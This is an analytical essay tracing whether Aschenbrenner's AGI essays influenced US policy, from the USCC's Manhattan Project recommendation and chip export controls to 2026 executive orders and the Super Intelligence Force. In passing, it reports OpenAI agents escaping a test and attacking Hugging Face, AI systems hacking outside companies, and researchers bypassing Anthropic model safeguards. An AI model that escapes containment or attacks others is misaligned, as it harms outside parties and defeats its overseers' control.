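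Helberg co-chaired the February hearing, whose transcript the USCC published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). In his opening statement, he described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, find a weakness in software or locate tanks in a satellite image. He argued that because China has four times America's population, it could have four times the economy, and perhaps four times the military, if it merely caught up technologically. He concluded that parity would mean the West was losing, and that "technology dominance should be our north star". Four months before Aschenbrenner published, Helberg already believed that AI would decide the contest with China and that America had to stay ahead. He therefore did not get the race framing from the essays, though they may have given him a date for AGI or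 a stronger argument.

A year later Kuiken told Axios that he wanted to get a "strategic North Star project off the ground". That phrase does not appear in the essays, and it is so common in Washington that his using it is not evidence that he took it even from Helberg, who sat on the same commission.

The hearing was the only one of the commission's six that year to deal mainly with emerging technology. The others covered consumer goods, the Middle East, trade policy, stockpiling and China's military strategy in the Pacific. Three of the February witnesses spoke chiefly about AI: Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Stokes and Beauchamp-Mustafaga appeared on a panel about China's "race to transform its military". Luong's prepared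 remarks, published by CSET, reviewed Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind it and the rules that govern it.

None of the nine people who testified came from a company building frontier AI models, and the essays had not yet been published when they spoke. If Aschenbrenner's argument reached the commission, it must have come some other way, perhaps through a commissioner's own reading, a private briefing or a conversation. The commission's staff also consulted experts outside the hearings, so the commission had many opportunities to hear the argument.

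### Was China racing to AGI?

The case for racing to build AGI depends partly on whether anyone else is trying to build it. The relevant chapter of the USCC's report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has plenty of evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to do so by 2030. In 2024 a state-backed fund raised $47.5 billion for semiconductors, and the government was building data centres in western provinces where power is cheap. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and surveillance.

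None of this shows a crash programme to build AGI. The premier's "AI+" initiative aimed to integrate digital technology into the rest of the economy. The chapter also describes China as mostly behind. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the three largest Chinese cloud companies had about 8 per cent of the world market, against 67 per cent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Engineers told the New York Times that Chinese generative AI trailed by at least a year, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years, although some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by June 2024. Chinese regulators were making companies test their models on tens of thousands of questions to check that the answers were politically safe.

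Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, called the evidence threadbare on the day the report came out. He found that AGI appeared only in the passages recommending the race, and that nothing in the 793 pages supported what Helberg had told Reuters. China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely considered an ordinary target for industrial growth and far too modest for a government that expected AGI to transform the economy. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States and later intelligence showed the opposite. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

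A reader objected that a public document from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed almost everyone's expectations. Lovely agreed that such statements deserve some scepticism, but answered that he did not have to prove that China wasn't racing. A commission whose job is to study China had made the race its leading recommendation but had published no evidence that China was racing, and he took this as a sign that there was little to find.

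The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and their report can include a classified annex. But Kuiken defended the project without relying on secret intelligence. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than they thought. DeepSeek had released R1 two weeks before the interview, which made his warning look prescient.

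Helberg made a factual claim about what China was doing, which the report does not support, whereas Kuiken argued for acting without waiting to find out. Lovely's criticism does not refute Kuiken's argument, but the same argument would justify a crash programme in almost any technology where China might be hiding progress, so it gives no reason to put AGI first. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company could build a strong model cheaply, but not that the Chinese state had a project like the one Kuiken wanted.

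Lovely also listed technical errors in the chapter. It mentions a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, describes OpenAI as "a closed model", and says generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, though they have no bearing on China's intentions. They also make it less likely that the staff who wrote the chapter had studied the essays, which open by detailing how OpenAI's models improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

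Work by the commission's own staff has since made the idea of a race less clear-cut. Luong, who testified in 2024 and later joined the USCC as an analyst, repeated its definition of AGI in a March 2026 staff paper. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) then explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply a system that equals human intelligence. Chinese policy links the term to aims such as higher manufacturing productivity. An American reading a translated document could therefore mistake a more ordinary goal for an announcement that Beijing is racing to AGI.

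Luong described China as trying to win by spreading cheap, open models through factories and services rather than through a single breakthrough. She cited an estimate that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on capital investment in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion, still far below the American figure. She left open whether China had chosen this strategy or had adapted to American limits on chip exports. Low spending therefore doesn't prove that China's leaders would refuse to race if they could get the chips.

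### Unanswered questions and the reception in Congress

Ball's main complaint was that the report never explained the policy more fully than in the recommendation itself, which was only a few sentences long. He asked how the commissioners could be sure that large AI models would bring a decisive military advantage, since AGI might turn out to be more like electricity or the computer than like a bomb. Armies depend on both, but a Manhattan Project for electricity would be strange. He also asked whether the United States would win a race run by governments, since China can build power stations quickly and its leaders could order companies to pool their chips in one place.

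Many of Ball's other questions were practical. He asked who would lead the project and choose between the technical approaches of rival laboratories, and whether those laboratories would have to merge. He also asked whether their researchers, many of whom are foreign citizens, could take part. The commission had not explained whether the public could use the finished system. Ball pointed out that federal agencies were pursuing antitrust cases against some of the companies the project would need.

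Kuiken answered one of these questions in an interview with Axios, saying the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan and Apollo projects had. That suggests he did not want to nationalise or merge the laboratories. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Randall Schriver, the commission's other representative in the interview, said he would worry most about complacency while China surged ahead.

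Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His reply did not address whether AGI's owner could control it. Brakel had made the same objection to Aschenbrenner two months before the commission reported.

When the interview appeared on 4 February 2025, the commissioners were still circulating the 11-week-old report among lawmakers and administration officials. Axios named no bill or sponsor for the AGI project. Congress was busy with reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later.

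By the end of that year, the commissioners were promoting other ideas. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to combine the offices that handle export controls and sanctions into a single body for economic statecraft. The list follows the order of the report's chapters, so the first item is not necessarily the most important. But when Kuiken discussed the report on the ChinaTalk podcast, the episode was advertised as covering the proposed body, supply chains, quantum software and synthetic biology. An AGI project was not among the advertised topics, though he may still have wanted one.

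### The recommendation beside the essays

| Point | Commission's recommendation | The essays |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Reach superintelligence before China |
| Date | None | A government project in some form by 2027 or 2028 |
| Role of companies | Contracts with several AI, cloud and data-centre firms | Leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily |
| Money | "Associated funding", with no figure | Trillions for chips and power |
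| Supplies | Highest defence priority rating | More gas power, faster permits and open federal land |
| Laboratory security | Not mentioned | Crash programme, vetting and a secure site |
| Control of the AI | Not mentioned | An unsolved problem |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | An alliance of democracies, with an offer to share benefits |

Both texts argue that AGI is worth a national effort and that America must get it first. They are also loosely similar on contracting, since both Aschenbrenner and Kuiken expected the government to work through private companies. But Kuiken, a former Armed Services Committee staffer, did not need the essays to think of that or of a defence priority rating.

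The recommendation lacks the details most particular to Aschenbrenner: a date, a merger and a secure site for a few hundred researchers. The lack of security measures is especially hard to explain if the commissioners borrowed closely from him, because in the same chapter they complain about Chinese theft of intellectual property and about Chinese companies renting American chips through the cloud. With those worries, they would have welcomed Aschenbrenner's chapter on stolen secrets. But the recommendation is short, and whoever wrote it may have read the essays and kept only the central idea.

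The commission also defines AGI differently. Aschenbrenner treats AGI and superintelligence as separate stages, while the commission's definition combines them. The first half describes a system "as good as" people across all domains, but the second half describes one that beats the best human minds "at every task", which is much closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. Someone drafting from the essays would probably have kept the two stages separate.

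The comparison with the Manhattan Project was familiar in Silicon Valley before the essays, and it came up again in Washington that summer. On 16 July the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order on AI that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of burdensome regulations and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

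The article about Trump's allies appeared six weeks after the essays, so they could have read Aschenbrenner first. But the reported plan has little in common with his beyond the "Manhattan Project" label and the worry about foreign adversaries. He wanted one project under government command, while they wanted several, along with lighter regulation and industry-led agencies. The article was also another possible source of the phrase for the USCC, which finished the text of its report three months later.

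### Citations and shared wording

The AGI recommendation has no citations. The chapter's numbered notes begin only after the list of recommendations, so any reference to Aschenbrenner in them would support a different statement. The commission wrote that AGI is "generally defined" in a certain way without naming anyone who defines it that way. Because the passage cites no sources, the lack of a reference to Aschenbrenner's essays is almost no evidence that they didn't influence it. It would be stronger evidence if the commissioners had listed the forecasts they relied on and left his out.

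They might also have preferred not to name him. A bipartisan body that wanted to persuade Congress would gain little by crediting a dismissed OpenAI employee who was running a fund based on the same forecast. In the published Axios interview, which the outlet had edited and condensed, neither Kuiken nor Schriver named anything he had read. Ball brought up the essays as a possible defence of the Manhattan Project comparison, because data centres costing $100 billion or more might require a national effort.

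Even a citation would prove only that an author knew of the essays by the time the text was finished. The citation in *America's Superintelligence Project* dates from 2025, so it doesn't show what the commissioners were reading in 2024.

Shared dates are even harder to interpret. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027". That range ends in the year Aschenbrenner forecast but starts two years earlier, and the 2027 date was circulating outside OpenAI before he published.

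## US policy towards China and a state-led AGI project before and after the essays

The USCC's recommendation was not binding. Presidents and the Commerce Department made the decisions that changed chip sales, laboratory security and the government's own AI work, several of them well before June 2024.

### Policy before the essays

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, published a final report saying that the United States had to win an AI competition with China. The report called for federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and for American chipmaking to stay two generations ahead of China's. The government was therefore already receiving official advice to treat AI as a race with China three years before Aschenbrenner published. But the report was mainly about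 spreading AI through the armed forces and the economy, and it did not propose a crash programme to build AGI.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Biden's AI adviser explained how the White House came to see computing power as a security matter. Buchanan dated his own conviction to 2018–2020, when researchers were working out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data. He cited a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's release of GPT-3 that May. That summer, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans should focus on computing power instead of data.

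Buchanan arrived at the White House in 2021 with a few colleagues who shared this view. He recalls that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied almost everyone else. In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that America should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The following month, less than two months before ChatGPT came out, the Commerce Department required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them.

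Buchanan was speaking with hindsight, but the Foreign Affairs article and the 2022 rule show that he held these views at the time. He also says the case for the controls never depended on AGI. Officials cited nuclear weapons and cryptology, for which such chips were already useful.

Nvidia responded by selling China slightly weaker chips that fell under the 2022 limits, and officials tightened the rule in October 2023. They also put 13 entities, made up of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, on a trade blacklist, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade-law bulletin from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Buchanan now wishes officials had used the 2023 technical measure in the first rule and had restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much sooner.

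Aschenbrenner also reasoned from the scaling laws. A policy that treats chips as the key to AI may resemble the essays only because Buchanan's group had drawn the same conclusion from the same research four years earlier.

### Biden's last months

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, less than five months after the essays appeared. It made intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority and told agencies to warn developers about hacking and spying. Biden had ordered his staff to write the memorandum in October 2023, and their original 270-day deadline was about seven weeks away when the essays came out. These measures look like a mild version of Aschenbrenner's chapter on security, but only the drafts could show whether anybody changed the text that summer because of the essays.

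In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips. It also imposed export controls on model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a trained model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that these controls initially covered the most advanced closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

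Aschenbrenner had written at length about the theft of weights, so the rule is a more plausible example of his influence than most policies. However, the 10^26 threshold came from Biden's executive order of October 2023. The rule also governed companies' lawful exports, while Aschenbrenner was worried about spies, whom export licensing would not stop. It barely took effect. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

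### Racing while selling chips

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for faster innovation, more data centres and power, and exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for secure data centres for military and intelligence agencies, and for help protecting developers from hackers and disloyal staff. But it relies on private companies to build the technology and proposes no government AGI project.

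Four months later, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The USCC had asked a year earlier for a programme to acquire AGI, but Trump directed the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI to speed up scientific research. Dubach points out that Trump had adopted the rhetoric Aschenbrenner predicted but not the institutions. The leading AI companies did not merge, and Congress did not appropriate trillions of dollars.

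Trump's chip policy moved in the opposite direction from the essays. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits, but it allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Commerce officials would now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it.

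Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions on the shipments. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and H200s passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Buchanan had wanted to withhold chips to keep America ahead, which was much the same reason Kessler gave for selling them. An official who adopted the essays' framing of AI as a race could therefore have supported either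 policy.

Aschenbrenner had been much clearer about the Gulf. Dubach quotes him asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" In November 2025 the administration authorised the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia.

### The June 2026 order and security memorandum

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding unknown weaknesses in software and that the company could share it only with trusted partners. A senior official later described Mythos as a "red flashing light" inside the administration, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. White House staff had spent months negotiating an order on government review of new models. Early versions would have compelled companies to share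 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, a republished Bloomberg report. Trump dropped a draft in May and signed another on 2 June.

The signed order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

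The final order differed less from the May draft than reports of a White House battle suggest. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies only two notable differences: the access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials to be consulted. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) also describes the text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. Trump's aides had earlier argued over whether review should be compulsory, but by the end they were arguing about how long a voluntary review should last.

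Trump replaced Biden's security memorandum three days later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The government could help vet staff, share intelligence about threats and guard data centres. Officials also had 90 days to produce a plan that should include highly secure computing sites for national-security work.

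Aschenbrenner had specifically asked for staff vetting and secure sites. But companies could refuse the help, and the memorandum told agencies to buy models from several suppliers, whereas he expected the leading laboratories to merge. The memorandum never mentions AGI or China. Ondrejka (2026) points out in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the proposed test range for AI systems depends on money from Congress. He is an executive at a military-software company and acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the range.

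Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the move from Biden's memorandum to Trump's as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that Trump also wanted to protect AI systems from foreign theft. Both administrations shared that concern, even though many of Biden's other AI policies were reversed. Their agreement makes it less likely that the policy depended on Aschenbrenner.

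### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A week after the memorandum, the government acted much more forcefully. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei on 12 June that Anthropic needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

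Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the decision to a scramble of about 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after it sought limits on how its models could be used.

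Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful. He relied on a 2018 export-control law, but a foreigner who types a question into a model running on American servers never receives the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

The episode supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would not leave powerful AI entirely to private companies. But Lutnick did not take over the laboratory or its research, and the reported trigger was a flaw Amazon had found that week, which could have worried officials who had read no AI forecasts. Aschenbrenner had wanted the government to settle questions of command before a crisis, but two years later Rasser complained that it had no standard process even for checking a security claim.

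### Chip rules and talks with China in late 2026

Commerce Department officials began tightening chip policy again on 31 May 2026, when they announced that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The requirement dated from November 2023 and had remained in force when the administration stopped enforcing parts of the Diffusion rule, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's notice *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) and a department statement quoted by Quartz (2026). The Next Web repeats an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime.

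On 16 November the administration moved to limit exports to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) place this just before Trump's trip to Asia. The Hindustan Times article also reports that his administration was divided over chip sales.

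The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing had been restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The end of sales may be due as much to Beijing as to Washington. It also complicates Dubach's judgement that export controls had loosened, which was based on events up to May 2026.

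Trump took contradictory positions on cooperating with China on AI. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that AI would probably be on the agenda when he met Xi in September. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* describes it as covering risk management, model testing and human oversight. Within days of the agreement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

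Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent told CNBC about the agreement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement included it. Trump also told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails, though they had not defined what that meant, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. He nevertheless opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). None of these reports mentions the benefit-sharing offer Aschenbrenner proposed.

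Technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence in late September. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), names the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office among the force's other leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Bessent are also members.

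The "Super Intelligence Force" is a coordinating committee. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to write a report on the risks of AI and the government's proper role.

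### Recommendations and outcomes

The table compares Aschenbrenner's main political recommendations with events up to late November 2026. "Adopted" means only that the government did something similar, whether or not anyone took the idea from him.

| What the essays urged | Outcome | What happened | Nearest other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government AGI project joined by the leading laboratories | Ignored so far | The laboratories remain separate, though his 2027–28 date has not passed | Agencies' preference for several suppliers |
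| Trillions from Congress for chips and power | Ignored | Private companies pay for most of the expansion | Companies' own access to capital |
| A crash programme on laboratory security | Partly adopted | Voluntary partnerships under the June 2026 memorandum | Biden's 2024 memorandum and Mythos |
| A chain of command settled before a crisis | Partly adopted | A task force coordinates policy but has no AGI project to command | AI systems that hacked outside companies |
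| Clusters in America or close democratic allies, above all not in the Gulf | Reversed | Chip exports to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Commercial deals with Gulf states |
| Faster permits, more gas power and open federal land | Largely adopted | Orders to speed up data-centre construction | Companies' need for electricity |
| A tight alliance of democracies | Ignored | Separate bilateral deals | Trump's transactional approach to allies |
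| Shared benefits for countries that give up superintelligence | Ignored | Talks with China about risk, without this offer | Rivalry with China |

The table omits chip controls because Aschenbrenner treated them more as something to expect than as a central demand. US officials introduced them before he wrote the essays, relaxed them in 2025 and early 2026, and partly tightened them again.

The chip controls and Washington's framing of AI as a race both predate Aschenbrenner's essays, so the essays did not start either. Trump's approval of chip sales to the Gulf suggests that Aschenbrenner did not have decisive influence over him. The essays may still have had some effect, since the government might have approved even more sales without them.

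The order of events is much weaker evidence of whether the essays influenced later policies that resemble them. If the alarm over Mythos and the essays were each enough to produce the security partnerships, the partnerships would have appeared on the same date even if one of them had been absent. Comparing officials who read the essays with similar officials who did not could separate the two effects, but no list of readers exists.

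Several measures closely followed shocks. Trump signed the order and the memorandum about two months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and Lutnick acted about a day after Amazon's warning. No similar cluster of decisions followed the essays in the summer of 2024, so the shocks explain the timing better than the essays do. The essays could still have affected the measures' content if they had prepared officials to see a software flaw as a threat to national security.

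### Whether officials expect AGI soon

Buchanan comes close to sharing Aschenbrenner's premise that AGI is imminent. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's presidency. But he says he has been convinced of AI's importance to national security since about 2020, years before the essays appeared.

David Sacks, Trump's first AI "czar", rejected the prediction of a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" to expect this. He saw several companies' models performing at similar levels and repeatedly overtaking one another. Yet weeks earlier he had said that the United States must win the AI race. If Sacks was right about the models, the race would be a long commercial contest with no single moment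 of victory, and a Manhattan Project would be unnecessary.

Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026 but kept his access to the president. In a last-minute call, he persuaded Trump to drop the May draft of the executive order. Sacks argued that almost any guardrail would concentrate power in a few large companies and give China a chance to overtake America. His venture-capital firm owned stakes in many AI start-ups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

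Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took Sacks's side. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles often pressed for more oversight. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, and helped draft plans for an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk stalled the plan by telling Trump they objected to an industry-funded regulator.

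Vice President JD Vance's position is less clear. He and other officials floated using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make AI companies disclose information and work with security agencies. That would have given the state some of the compulsory power a national project might need. But in September he said the companies' requests for regulation felt to him "like a bit of a Trojan horse".

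The officials who wanted more oversight were reacting mainly to what existing models had already done. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked the software company Hugging Face, which made these officials more afraid of losing control of AI. Someone could support Bessent's regulator even if they didn't expect AGI until 2050. Neither newspaper report records any of these officials forecasting AGI by 2027, although their private views may go further than the reasons they gave publicly.

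Trump's own language sounds closest to Aschenbrenner's. In September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But four days earlier, when reporters asked whether he worried that AI might cause human extinction, he said he did not, and that America led China by about a year. He often says "superintelligence", but he uses the word as a new name for AI in general, so it does not show that he expects machines far more capable than people.

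Clayton also rejected a pause and called superintelligence "a national security issue" in an interview described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. But he drew a comparison with aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and its safety. That suggests a long period in which many private companies operate under public rules, which would be a strange plan for someone who expected one laboratory to gain a decisive lead by 2028. His task force's report is due around the start of February 2027.

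## Data-centre and power spending before and after the essays

Washington went furthest in meeting Aschenbrenner's requests on construction, which were for faster permits, more gas power and access to federal land. Companies also spent roughly as much as he had forecast. He had made that forecast by extending trends that were already several years old, so the spending does not show that the essays caused the buildout.

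### The forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast the size of the largest cluster for training a single model and, separately, the world's total yearly investment in AI. He measured clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. He called all the figures rough.

| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of that cluster | Its power | World AI investment in the year |
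|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

Aschenbrenner started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022. He multiplied that figure by ten every two years because training compute had been growing at about that rate. He allowed one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. He expected total investment to grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year and passing $1 trillion in 2027. By his estimate, AI worldwide would use power equal to 5 per cent of American electricity production in 2026 and 20 per cent in 2028.

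Aschenbrenner expected revenue to justify the spending. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024, and he argued that companies would keep ordering more chips as long as the last order paid off. If he was right, the buildout did not depend on people reading his essays.

### What was under way by June 2024

The performance of the leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months since 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Each year, companies used about 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was about 1.6 times as powerful.

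In February 2024 the press reported that Sam Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion for chips and the infrastructure to run them, and in March that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer, Stargate, for 2028. Aschenbrenner cited both projects. He also expected Microsoft and Google to make more than $50 billion each in capital investments in 2024, and Meta and Amazon's cloud business more than $40 billion each. The chipmaker AMD, which he said was surely much less convinced about AGI than he was, had forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. He thought this implied over $700 billion of total AI spending.

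American electricity generation had grown by barely 5 per cent in a decade. Utilities had recently raised their forecast of demand, but Aschenbrenner thought even the new forecast was far too low.

Some of the largest sites operating in late 2026 also date from this period. Amazon announced an $11 billion data-centre campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, in April 2024. The developer Crusoe began building in Abilene, Texas, in June, on what became the first Stargate site. The essays can't have caused either project, but they could have encouraged the companies to expand them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now estimates the Indiana site's cost at $39.3 billion, although that figure may not cover the same equipment as Amazon's $11 billion.

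### From the White House meeting to the permitting order

On 12 September 2024, Biden administration officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, along with executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the power industry, to discuss electricity and permits for AI data centres. Afterwards the White House set up a task force to coordinate data-centre policy. Bloomberg reported later that month that OpenAI had pitched the administration on data centres that would each need 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

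The meeting took place three months after the essays appeared, but the companies there needed electricity and would have had reason to ask for it anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was making a similar case in late 2024. It pointed to a 5-gigawatt campus planned in Brazil for AI work that the United States could not power, and to Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42. It also counted America's natural gas as an advantage. Aschenbrenner had likewise warned about foreign sites and recommended American gas. Somebody at IFP may well have read him, but the deals alone gave it reason to worry.

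Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. It required the defence and energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for gigawatt-scale data centres, with the aim of having them running by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner had also asked for federal land, but he was willing to give up clean power for speed, while the order required companies to bring enough clean power for their sites.

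A week later, President Trump stood beside Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison at the White House as they announced Stargate, now a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. The name shows that the project grew out of discussions that predate the essays, though the partners and budget had changed. The other main backer was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Aschenbrenner had warned against putting "free-flowing Middle Eastern cash" before national security, though his main fear was that the clusters would be in the Gulf.

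Dubach calls Stargate "functionally a national-security PPP [public-private partnership] under commercial wrapping". That description is generous to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project, since the partners announced private funding and ownership, and Trump promised only to help with permits and power.

Trump's order of 23 July 2025 on data-centre permits is the closest match to what Aschenbrenner wanted. It revoked Biden's order and covered projects that would cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It told agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review, open federal land to them and consider offering loans or grants. The power plants it covered could burn gas or coal.

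The order cites no source. American energy companies had been asking for shorter environmental reviews for years, and Trump had supported fossil fuels long before he took an interest in AI, so he had reasons to sign it apart from the essays.

### Resistance in 2026

Aschenbrenner wrote that the barriers to building in the United States were "entirely self-made". He meant regulation and climate pledges, and did not discuss the people who would live near the sites.

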